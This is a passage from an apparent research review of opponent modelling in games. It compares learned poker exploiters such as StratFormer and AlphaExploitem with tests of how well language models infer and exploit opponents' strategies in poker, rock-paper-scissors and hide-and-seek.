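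These results do not show that modelling the opponent increased anyone's winnings. Each person met each agent only once, so an agent had at most five of that person's turns to learn from.

### Is the training pool a library under another name?

A network can learn to make the same predictions as Bayesian matching. Suppose a programmer trains one on equal numbers of the tight, equilibrium and loose Kuhn players from the third section, to predict whether the opponent will call a bet from a king. Among the training records with three calls in ten bets, the three types would appear in proportion to the posterior weights calculated in that section, and the opponent would call the next bet 29.5% of the time. Predicting that frequency minimises the expected loss, so a perfectly trained network would give the same answer as Bayes' rule with those three profiles.

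It would also make the same mistakes, such as predicting that an opponent who has called 30 of 100 bets will call about 39% of the time. A pool with many strengths of each type, like StratFormer's, avoids this error because it includes players in between. But the training loss does not determine what a network does with a history unlike any in the pool.

StratFormer's test says little about such histories, because the test opponents came from the same procedure as the training pool. AlphaExploitem's test is more useful. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones, which is true of its winnings in Leduc hold'em. But the new Leduc opponents were also easier to exploit. A fairer measure is its gain over equilibrium play as a share of a best response's gain:

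| Game | Opponents from training | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 92% | 38% |
| Leduc hold'em | 62% | 45% |

The 38% is probably too high. One of the new Kuhn players switches between maniac and folder every 50 hands. The researchers list its best-response value as 0.333 chips per hand, but a player who recognised each switch at once would win 0.625, the average of the best-response values against the two styles. Using 0.625 instead lowers the share to 30%.

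AlphaExploitem still won more than twice as much as equilibrium play from the new opponents in both games, whereas the library methods in Nguyen and colleagues' tests gained nothing useful from opponents outside their library. But the two tests differ in difficulty. Murgoci and colleagues made their new Leduc players by combining or altering the training styles, while Nguyen and colleagues' outside opponents acted at random. The evidence so far is that a trained network can handle players similar to those in its training pool, though clearly less efficiently. Neither approach has been shown to handle an entirely different kind of player.

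Neither system limits how much it could lose by misreading the opponent, as a restricted response with a checked budget does. Li and Huang note that the risk such learned exploiters take is whatever their opponent model implies.

### Giving a language model the hand history

A language model has learned a lot of poker advice from its training text, and it can receive a whole match history as text, but many tests measure only how well it plays. In the PokerSkill experiments mentioned in the first section, Li, Wang and Huang started a new conversation for each hand, so the model had no record of how its opponent had played earlier hands. The added rules more than halved GPT-5.5's losses by helping it interpret its own situation. The opponent also played close to equilibrium, which left little to learn.

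Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed the poker competition in *Game Arena* to reward adaptation. Ten language models available in February 2026 played two-player no-limit hold'em in episodes of 100 hands. Each model received the full text of all earlier hands in the episode, including both players' cards, even when a hand ended in a fold. Its instructions were to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's habits.

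Every pair of models played 20,000 hands, with each deal played twice so that both models held both sets of cards. GPT-5.2 won an average of 0.47 big blinds per hand and GPT-5 mini lost 0.95. Some habits were conspicuous enough to exploit. GPT-5 mini, for example, raised 98% of the time when first to act. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only two of the other eight models. These figures do not separate adaptation from general playing strength. Comparing early hands with late ones, or the same models with and without the history, would help.

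Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measured adaptation directly, but in small models. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and three other games against four opponents, one of which always bet. The models had either a running summary of earlier hands or a summary plus a transcript of recent ones. A model that was adapting should have moved closer to a best response over the 2,000 hands of a match. The results were inconclusive for all 30 combinations of model, game and type of memory.

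Memory did change how the models played. Without it, OLMo-2 always took the same action in Kuhn poker when it had the same choices, whatever its card. With the summary and transcript, this was true of only 29% of its decisions. But Kingston and colleagues did not test whether a longer prompt with no useful history would have the same effect.

Each model also estimated the probabilities of the opponent's possible hidden cards or moves, and these estimates were compared with the correct probabilities for an equilibrium opponent. Without memory, the models misplaced 25 to 29 percentage points of probability on average. Ignoring the opponent's actions would have given an error of only 17 to 23 points. The estimates were less accurate with the fuller memory.

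### Inferring the opponent's rule

Language models do better at finding patterns when only the opponent's rule is hidden. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested them in repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. A win added three points and a loss subtracted one.

Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the throw that beats the other player's previous one. A player who notices this rule should follow rock with scissors. If the program divides its other 10% equally between the remaining throws, this reply earns 2.65 points per round on average, compared with 0.67 for random play. Leading language models won more often than people did and could beat more complex programs.

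An opponent's strategy is harder to infer when the opponent is learning. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a hide-and-seek game in which the hider and seeker each choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't. The simplest learning opponent tracks how often the other player chooses each place. A second-level opponent models a player who learns this way, and a third-level opponent models a second-level player, much like the recursive modelling described earlier. Because the researchers wrote these opponents, they knew the exact probability of every action and could score a prediction without waiting to see what the opponent did.

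They gave GPT-5.4 different amounts of information:

| Information given to GPT-5.4 | Result |
|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules | predicted the next action's probability to within 0.1 percentage points in 96% of cases |
| Only the history of play | typical error of 25 percentage points |
| Only the history, with a request to estimate the opponent's beliefs as well | typical error of 24 percentage points |

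The one-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In two other samples of matches, always answering 50% gave a typical error of 23 or 24 points, so GPT-5.4 seems to have learned little from the history. Its estimates of what the opponent believed were less accurate than a constant answer of 50%.

When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed, it chose the best action in 96% of decisions, up from 67%. The test covered only 54 decisions, but it suggests that inferring the belief was harder for the model than using it. In an earlier experiment cited by Kingston and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 could predict that an opponent would alternate between two actions but failed to act on the prediction.

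Prompting a model to reason in explicit steps sometimes helped in live play. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to describe the opponent's strategy, predict its next action and work out the best reply before choosing. Against the third-level opponent, this improved the model's score by 9.0 points per 50-round match when it was the hider. When it was the seeker, its score improved by 1.7 points, which may have been due to chance.

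The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the opponent's action probabilities. When the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, training reduced the typical error from 28 percentage points to 10. The model had learned to use this description rather than infer one from the history. In a new set of matches, its error was 11 points with the description and 23 without it.

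They then continued training two versions, including the description in every example for the first and in only half of the examples for the second. When tested on the history alone, the first had a typical error of 22 points and the second 18. The second version's predictions were better for the second- and third-level opponents, though the third-level improvement could have been chance, and worse for the simplest learner.
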